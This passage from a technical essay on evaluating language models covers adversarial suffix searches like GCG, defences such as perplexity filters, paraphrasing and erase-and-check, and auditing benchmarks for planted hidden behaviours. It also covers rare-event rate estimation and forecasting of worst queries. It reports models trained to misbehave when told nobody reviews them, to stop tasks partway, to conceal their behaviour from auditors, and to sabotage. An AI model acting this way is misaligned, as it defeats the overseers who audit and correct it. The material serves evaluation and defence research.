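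| Too few steps | The loss is still falling when the run ends | A longer run succeeds |
| Objective that doesn't fit | The model would write a limerick, but never with the target opening | A different opening, or a judge's score, works |
| Wrong part of the input | Only certain system instructions lead to verse, and the search changes only the user's message | A search over the system instructions succeeds |
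| Obstructing defence | A filter rejects every candidate before the model reads it | The same search succeeds with the filter off |

Running the search for longer or more times helps when the optimiser is weak or the run was short. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, a single run fails 90% of the time, but twenty runs all fail only 12% of the time. Extra computing helps much less if the model never uses the target opening or a filter rejects every candidate. Each run's chance of success is then close to zero, and twenty failures provide little more evidence than one. An evaluator needs some reason to think that the runs wouldn't all fail for the same cause before treating repeated failures as strong evidence that the behaviour is absent.

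Models built for testing often have behaviours triggered by a part of the input that a suffix search doesn't change. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models to misbehave only when the system instructions said that nobody would review the replies. One of them, given a list of items to work through, did only some and then stopped. GCG changes only the end of the user's message, so it would have to find a string with the same effect as the notice in the system instructions.

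### Defences that obstruct the search

Defences that obstruct a search are easy to study because a researcher can switch them on and off. Soon after GCG's release, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) studied several defences against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They first optimised 20-token suffixes for 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together, which took about 513,000 model evaluations, and then tested the defences on those suffixes.

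One defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt whose perplexity reaches a threshold. GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so their perplexity is high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's harmful requests, so all of those requests passed without a suffix. A stricter version applied the same kind of test to every stretch of ten tokens. On five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed either version.

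Without the filter, the same suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% to Guanaco. An evaluator who tested only the filtered systems would have seen almost no successes, although the models behind the filter hadn't changed. The filter also does little to stop failures triggered by readable prompts, such as the short, ordinary ones that ARCA found for senators' names.

The filters would also have blocked some ordinary users. Jain and colleagues tested the filters on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality. The whole-prompt version rejected about 6% on average, and the ten-token version about 9%. For Guanaco, the ten-token version rejected 16%. They considered it "untenable" to drop one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

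They also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase the user's prompt, so that the chat model saw only the new wording. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, so each model complied about as often as it had without a suffix. Alpaca answered almost every harmful request anyway. Its rate fell a little because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused. The defence also made answers to ordinary requests worse, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco, possibly in part because ChatGPT occasionally answered a request instead of rewording it.

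Another defence, retokenisation, randomly breaks the prompt into smaller tokens than usual. It cut the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of the same kind of request without a suffix from 6% to 11%. Evidently, Vicuna's training on text split in the usual way had not prepared it to refuse as reliably when the text was split differently.

Adversarial training is meant to change the model itself by including attacks in its training data. Producing a single GCG suffix could take hours, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people instead. They trained Alpaca further to refuse these prompts, which lowered its compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but only from 96% to 95% when a suffix was attached. When they also penalised harmful answers, the model kept repeating one token and was practically unusable. The retraining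 by Qi and colleagues showed that training can work better than this, but the most effective defences in the 2023 study by Jain and colleagues did not change the model.

Jain and colleagues also let the search take the perplexity filter into account. In most settings, the search had trouble finding suffixes that both passed the filter and made the model comply, although some still got through. They attributed this difficulty to the weak text optimisers of the time and warned that better ones might change the result. Some defences that stopped a fixed search have failed against a search adapted to them.

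It makes sense for an evaluator to search the model with its defences off, then test the complete system, and report both results. If the model fails and the system doesn't, the developer is relying on the defence. The report should also state the search budget. GCG takes five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and Jain and colleagues argue that a defence which greatly increases the computation needed is worth having even if it can be beaten. "No failure in 513,000 evaluations" is useful information about how much computation it takes to find a failure, but it doesn't mean that no failure exists.

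### What a certificate would prove

A certificate relies on a proof instead of a search. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels text harmful or harmless. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased *d* tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

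The proof concerns a request *r* followed by a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the erased versions is *r* itself, with exactly the suffix removed. So if the filter labels *r* harmful on its own, the program rejects *r* with any such suffix attached. Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, and the proof covers them all without anyone having to test them.

Testing the filter on plain requests, without suffixes, is enough to measure the guarantee. If the filter recognises 95 of 100 plain requests for verse, no suffix of up to *d* tokens will get any of those 95 past it. The guarantee doesn't cover the other five.

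The guarantee assumes that the added text comes at the end, is no longer than *d* tokens, and doesn't change how the request divides into tokens. It also applies only to the filter, and the model might still write a limerick for anyone who reached it another way. The guarantee is therefore of little use against accidental failures. If an innocent question about teapots happened to trigger a limerick, the filter would correctly let it through, because the question itself is harmless.

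Each prompt takes *d* + 1 runs of the filter, or 21 when *d* is 20, and every run is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, the program would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions overlap heavily, but it can't be lower than the filter's false-alarm rate on whole prompts. Wider guarantees need many more runs. Covering a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a 100-token prompt would take about 1,800, and covering 20 tokens scattered through the prompt would take more than 10²⁰.

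### AuditBench

No practical method can certify a model's behaviour on every prompt, so evaluators need another way to find out how often a search misses a behaviour that is there. One way is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Anthropic ran a blind game of this kind in 2025, and three of the four teams of researchers found the hidden objective. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and had it examine many more models.

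AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another gets steadily more excited as a conversation goes on.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents that described it, written as reports of fictional tests. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of answers that reveal nothing, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the model's earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations produced 56 models.

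Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before KTO training against confession, and on about 2% after it. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did in scenarios designed to bring it out, so an auditor who fails to name a model's behaviour has missed something the model does.

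The auditor is a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that can always chat with the model and, in most set-ups, has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times per model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
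| User-message sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. User-message sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. These techniques helped only when a second language model produced many varied prompts for them. Tools that read or change the model's internal activations did less well than the top three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and then with SFT, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

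AuditBench gives no detection rate for ARCA or GCG, because none of its 13 set-ups used a gradient-based search for prompts. Even its best set-up missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, despite having ten guesses each time.

The training method greatly affected how hard a behaviour was to find. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the KTO models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tried the tools only on the easier models would have expected them to do far better on the harder ones.

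A search can miss a behaviour because its inputs leave out what triggers it. With the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, the agent rarely mentioned Anthropic in ordinary chat, so it rarely saw the behaviour. When the helper had the model write user messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT-trained version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

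An auditor can also miss a behaviour, however good the underlying search is, by misreading the evidence or not using a tool it has. Agents investigating the increasingly excited model had Petri transcripts with explicit descriptions of its rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never used text completion.

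AuditBench's success rates may overstate how well real audits would do. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than one that emerges during normal training. Every model in the suite also has a planted behaviour, so the rates measure misses but not false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them and identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide, though, and with only three of them, an audit that missed 63% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

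### A direct test of GCG

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested GCG and other search methods on a related problem with a known answer. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers look meaningless, but training another copy of the model on them can pass on the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers then used each method to search for the original instruction, based on 10,000 of these examples.

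Each method looked for the instruction *s* that makes the numbers most probable. Averaged over all the data the model could have produced, the loss is

loss(*s*) = entropy + KL(numbers under the true instruction ‖ numbers under *s*)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the numbers are under the true instruction, so it is the same for every *s*. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the true instruction has the lowest possible loss. Under mild conditions, no other instruction has a loss that low. The experiments used a finite, filtered sample, so the result holds only approximately there. Even so, neither a poorly fitting objective nor searching the wrong part of the input can easily explain a failure in this test.

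Each method had 20 runs, five for each of four animals.

| Prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal | How often the model then chose the animal as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| No instruction | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

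GCG's prompts closed nearly half of the gap in loss between no instruction and the true one, but they never named the animal. They also barely changed the model's stated favourite, so they weren't just unreadable versions of the right answer. They may have captured something else about the data, such as the format of the sequences, though Hu and colleagues don't establish this. Besides GCG and GBDA, four other gradient-based methods, including a version of GCG that also rewards fluent text, failed in all 20 runs. All of them had at least as much compute as SALVE.

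SALVE, the researchers' own method, also uses gradients, but to optimise a soft prompt of 128 continuous embeddings rather than to choose tokens. It then puts the soft prompt where the system instructions would go and asks the model to write out those instructions. The program builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions with the lowest loss after each round. LARGO, an earlier method, also has the model put a soft prompt into words, but without the sentence-by-sentence search.

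GCG found nothing in all twenty searches, even though the numbers contained a hidden preference each time. Someone who had run only GCG might well have concluded that there was none.

The test differs from an ordinary audit because the preference was hidden in training data rather than in the model under examination. It was also unusually hard, and several of the other methods did recover related prompts when the data openly reflected the instruction. SALVE itself did much worse when the researchers created the preference by changing the model's activations instead of giving it an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search tested a prompt that named the animal, but a more generic prompt scored higher because it fitted the numbers better. The objective seems to have caused these misses, since the optimiser had already found what the researchers were looking for.

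### Looking for hidden behaviour by fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues used fine-tuning to avoid searching for the trigger. They first tried ten prompting techniques on their five misbehaving models and on five matched controls, which behave well whatever the system instructions. Half of the techniques supplied the start of a reply, and the rest asked the model to speak as something other than an assistant. Across 100 replies per technique from each model, the misbehaving models and the controls showed the unwanted behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

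They then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the notice about reviewing, but updated only a random fraction *p* of the parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. With 5% of the parameters, each misbehaving model came to show its own behaviour more strongly than its control did. The fraction matters a good deal. With too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn the behaviour. To compare different behaviours, the researchers divide the score after limited training by the score after full training:

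recovered elicitability = score with fraction *p* trained / score with all parameters trained

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. The separation was clearest with 10% to 20% of the parameters. The training examples were related to the planted behaviours but not identical to them. However, the researchers had chosen those seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly.

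Kane and colleagues compared their results with the large evolutionary search in Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), *WeirdChat*, but did not test a gradient-based prompt search. The evolutionary search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

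This gives an empty search some independent support, more than rerunning the same search would, because the two methods work so differently that they are unlikely to fail for all the same reasons. But nobody planted these behaviours, so nobody knows whether a prompt for angry replies exists. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and it doesn't reveal the prompt that triggers it.

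An auditor may not notice when an audit fails. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) examined adapters, small sets of added parameters that make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. The tests used seven models with planted behaviours, including one that switched to French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and one model without a planted behaviour. An existing adapter described some behaviours correctly almost every time and others never. For the behaviours it never described correctly, over 95% of its descriptions named a wrong behaviour, so an auditor would have seen a confident finding instead of an empty result. The new adapter detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false descriptions, but it has to be trained on the audited model's own fine-tuning data. The paper mainly compared it with the older adapter,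 not with a prompt search.

### How much confidence a failed search earns

A failed search should lower an evaluator's suspicion by an amount that depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour, and let *s* be the share of such models on which the search would find it. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after an empty result is

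π(1 − *s*) / (π(1 − *s*) + 1 − π)

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some prompt makes the model write verse. The table uses AuditBench's rates as estimates of *s*. They are only rough estimates, because AuditBench's agent always makes ten guesses and so never returns an empty result.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Suspicion after an empty search |
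|---|---|---|
| 0% | A search that never finds the behaviour | 20% |
| 22% | Average tool on the hardest AuditBench models | 16% |
| 58% | Best tool on all AuditBench models | 10% |
| 87% | Best tool on models trained on documents, then with SFT | 3% |

For GCG, the closest figure to a detection rate is 0 of 20, from the test with number sequences. If those runs were independent, that result would still be consistent with a detection rate as high as 14%, and at that rate an empty search would lower a 20% suspicion that the behaviour is present to about 18%. A failed GCG search is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks a faint, hidden trait. It would be much stronger evidence in a test of whether a model like the 2023 version of Vicuna refuses direct requests, because GCG overcame 99% of those refusals. An evaluator can't assume that GCG's detection rate on one problem applies to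 another.

An evaluator with access to the weights can measure how often their search misses the behaviour they are looking for. They plant the behaviour in copies of the model, varying the trigger and the training, and run the same search they intend to use on the original. If it finds the behaviour in 20 out of 20 copies, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 14% of such cases. If they had thought there was a 20% chance that the original model had the behaviour, an empty result would then lower that to about 3% or less. This holds only if the real behaviour is no harder to find than the planted ones, so the copies should include some that the evaluator has trained to conceal it.

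## From a found prompt to a probability

A successful search returns a prompt that proves the model can show the target behaviour, but this prompt gives little evidence of how often the model would show it in use.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and its users send three-token prompts chosen uniformly at random. If exactly one of the billion possible prompts makes the model write a limerick, the rate is one in a billion. A gradient-guided search might find that prompt after 3,000 tests, but that wouldn't change the rate. The length of a search depends mainly on how steadily the score rises as the search approaches a working prompt. On another model, all 1,000 prompts that begin with a particular pair of tokens might work. That model would write limericks a thousand times as often, yet the search might take just as long.

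At a million prompts a day, users of the first model would get an unwanted limerick about once every 2.7 years. A developer who worried only about accidents could reasonably leave the problem alone, but not one who also worried about deliberate use, because anyone who has the prompt gets a limerick on every attempt.

Real users don't choose tokens at random. People type "Florida governor", one of ARCA's finds, far more often than uniform sampling would produce it, and they almost never type a particular string of gibberish. The rate of a behaviour therefore depends on the distribution of prompts, which a search doesn't provide.

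### Importance sampling

An evaluator can search for failures and still recover a rate by keeping track of how strongly the search favoured the prompts it found. The standard technique is importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of prompt *x* in the distribution of interest, and *q*(*x*) its probability in a second distribution that favours promising prompts. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the prompt triggers the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

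rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The evaluator estimates the right-hand side by drawing prompts from *q*, giving each one that works a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and every other prompt a weight of zero, and averaging the weights.

In the three-token example, suppose *q* produces the working prompt 10% of the time. In 100 draws it comes up about ten times, each time with a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.1, or 10⁻⁸. The average over all 100 draws is 10 × 10⁻⁸ / 100 = 10⁻⁹, the true rate. Direct sampling would need about ten billion draws to produce the prompt ten times.

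The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs, provided *q* gives every working prompt some chance of being drawn. But an evaluator usually has only one run, and its estimate can be far off. Suppose a second prompt also works, so that the true rate is two in a billion, but *q* picks the second prompt only once in a million draws. A run of 100 draws will miss it 99.99% of the time, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In the remaining 0.01% of runs, the second prompt gets a weight of 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁶, or 0.001, and the estimate is about one in 100,000, which is 5,000 times too high.

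### A sampler built from GCG

GCG can't supply these weights. It keeps the best of its candidates at every step, and nobody can practically compute the probability that a run would arrive at a particular prompt. Wu and Hilton therefore adapted its gradient-guided replacement into a random step. Their method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), samples from

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(*M*(*x*) / *T*)

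where ∝ means "is proportional to", *M*(*x*) is the raw score that the model gives the target token after prompt *x*, and *T* is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates the samples on prompts with high scores.

At each step, the program picks a random position in the prompt and uses the gradient to estimate how each replacement token would change the score. It draws a replacement at random, favouring tokens with a high estimate and a high probability under *p*. It then either moves to the new prompt or keeps the current one. The program sets the probability of moving so that, in the long run, it visits each prompt in proportion to *q*(*x*).

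Wu and Hilton also tried a simpler method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), which treats each position separately and raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's score on average. It works poorly when the score depends on combinations of tokens, for instance if the score is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In each distribution, the tokens are independent of one another. The target behaviour was always the model choosing one particular token as its top prediction. For each distribution and model, they chose 256 target tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they knew from their brute-force runs of 4.3 billion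 prompts. Each method was allowed 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling would average less than one success even for the most common targets.

### Estimating a rate without a working prompt

Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the behaviour, and its estimate is zero when it finds none. Activation extrapolation, the other approach Wu and Hilton tested, doesn't need such prompts. It records the model's activations or output scores on ordinary random prompts and extrapolates from them to the values that would produce the behaviour.

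The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target token's score minus the top score on each prompt. Suppose this difference averages −6 with a standard deviation of 1. If the difference followed a normal distribution, a few thousand prompts would be enough to estimate that it reaches zero about once in a billion prompts. But the answer depends on the far tail of the distribution, and a sample that small shows only the middle.

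Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the activation just before the model's output into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It combines every first part with every second part, turning *n* real activations into *n*² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. Suppose the model outputs that token only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 1,000 prompts. A sample of 1,000 real prompts will probably contain none where both parts are unusual, but about one of the million combinations will have both. This estimate is accurate if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the two unusual values never occur together in a real prompt, QLD will give an estimate of one in a million when the true rate is zero.

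| Method | Needs working prompts | Accuracy in Wu and Hilton's test |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | Yes | Better than ITGIS on the larger models |
| ITGIS | Yes | Better than MHIS on the smaller models |
| QLD | No | Worse than both sampling methods |
| GLD | No | Barely better than one constant guess for all targets |

These are averages over the eight distributions, and the results varied a good deal between them. For example, ITGIS did much better than MHIS on Spanish text, while MHIS did better on strings of hexadecimal digits. Wu and Hilton think MHIS did relatively better on the larger models because the effects of tokens depend more on one another in those models.

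Although sampling performed better, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is more interested in extrapolation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, which is a random-looking code that nobody can work backwards from. No feasible search would find a prompt that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but by treating the codes as random, we can immediately estimate that the model outputs the chosen one at a rate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

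A deceptive model might pose a similar problem if it behaved well until it saw convincing evidence that its developers had deployed it. A search might never find that evidence. ARC suggests defining a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, and estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour under it. A developer could also train the model to lower the estimated rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the prompts found, whereas training against an extrapolated estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search had found.

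These are still hopes, because the experiments covered only models with at most four layers, prompts without natural structure and behaviours one token long. Even in this setting, extrapolation did worse than search.

### Estimates of zero and the cost of guessing too low

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions. For the rarest targets, MHIS and ITGIS often found no working prompt and therefore gave an estimate of zero. An evaluator who trusted such an estimate would conclude that the behaviour never happens.

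Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. To avoid that, they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu proposed a rule that works without the adjustment, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true rate *r* it is

loss = ∫ (*t* − *r*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *t* = *r* to *t* = the estimate

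The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent *α* sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. A further scaling factor keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at a true rate of 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. With *ε* close to zero, a tenfold error gives the following losses.

| Estimate | Loss with *α* = 1.5 | Loss with *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
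| Ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |

Setting *α* to 2 and *ε* to 0 gives Wu and Hilton's original rule, which penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, which estimates a rare event's probability in stages. It starts with a sample of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until the activations produce the token. If it keeps a tenth at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

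With *α* at 1.5, GA-AMLS was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With *α* at 2, QLD did better. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, and a rule that mainly penalises underestimates gives this error little weight. GA-AMLS's estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from target to target, and some were far too low.

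The best estimator therefore depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If an evaluator is deciding whether a model might cause a disaster, QLD is the safer choice, because an overestimate wastes some effort but an underestimate could be catastrophic. If a team has to spend a week investigating every alarm, GA-AMLS is more useful.

The comparison is least reliable for the rarest targets. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four successes, so the rate treated as true has a standard error of about 48%. QLD and GA-AMLS can also count activations that no real prompt would produce, so Parulekar and Liu treat the two methods' estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs checking against real prompts.

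### Estimates for larger models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage, but some methods now work on ordinary chat models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its prompts. The researchers add a steering vector to the model's activations, which makes harmful answers more common, and sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

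The study also shows that a single greedy answer can miss harmful behaviour that repeated sampling finds. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. They then had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another.

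This method requires white-box access and a suitable altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an altered model by sampling only from the original. It periodically shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the target behaviour.

For black-box models, Eshra and colleagues estimate rates in stages, much as GA-AMLS does, but over prompts instead of activations. They studied wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers. Their program generates prompts from a fixed random process, keeps those that produce the longest answers, varies them, and repeats. It multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to get the rate. On GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, this took as few as 200 evaluations. The rates varied substantially with the process that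 generated the prompts. The researchers say the rates are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often users would see the behaviour.

### Forecasting the worst query

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones, the first author of the ARCA paper, developed a way to do this from elicitation probabilities with a different group of co-authors. Even if a thousand test queries produce no failures, some have a higher elicitation probability than others, and a larger sample would probably contain a query with a higher probability than any of them. The method forecasts how fast the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

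It first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score is about −2.6 when *p* is one in a million and 0.37 when *p* is 0.5. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest of many independent values follows one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel value exceeds *ψ* is

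*S*(*ψ*) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(*ψ* − *μ*) / *β*))

where *μ* sets the distribution's position and *β* its spread. When *ψ* is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−*z*) is almost equal to *z* for tiny *z*. So in the tail

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ −(*ψ* − *μ*) / *β* = *aψ* + *b*

with *a* = −1/*β* and *b* = *μ*/*β*. This is a straight line, and the individual scores have a tail of the same form. Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, which gives

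−log *n* = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log *p* = e^(−*μ*) × *n*^(−*β*)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests for verse, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that each further tenfold increase in queries will reduce it by a third again.

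| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each test request would probably have seen no verse. According to the forecast, though, a million requests should include one that produces verse about once in 15 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest test scores rather than to two points.

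### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

The forecast fell within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones were.

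The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimating is the safer error, since an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

To save computing, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer per substance. In the limerick example, this would mean measuring only "There once was a teapot of tin" and ignoring every other first line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* identifies this shortcut as a limitation and offers its own estimates as a replacement. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled many answers to each query and counted any that contained a relevant keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in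 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. However, this check used just 10,000 queries per substance, and the method had little to extrapolate from unless some queries about a substance had already produced the keyword in testing.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure across all the queries. Those forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

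### When real queries differ from test queries

The derivation assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers adapt their queries and that users apply models in new ways. If somebody published a suffix that always made the model write verse, the example's forecast of 6.5% would be wrong once anyone used it.

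Developers can at least bring the test closer to ordinary use by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the replays as their forecast of the rate in use. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, counting only kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in use changed by at least half. The method is hardest to apply when a model uses software tools, because the simulation may have to recreate files or websites as they were. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations. Evaluators can use public collections of chats, but these don't represent a product's traffic.

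Forecasts can also improve if the model becomes more predictable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) splits training tasks at random into a small set and a large one, and trains agents so that a forecast from the small set matches the worst result in the large one. This still assumes a shared distribution, since both sets come from the same tasks.

### Optimising or forecasting

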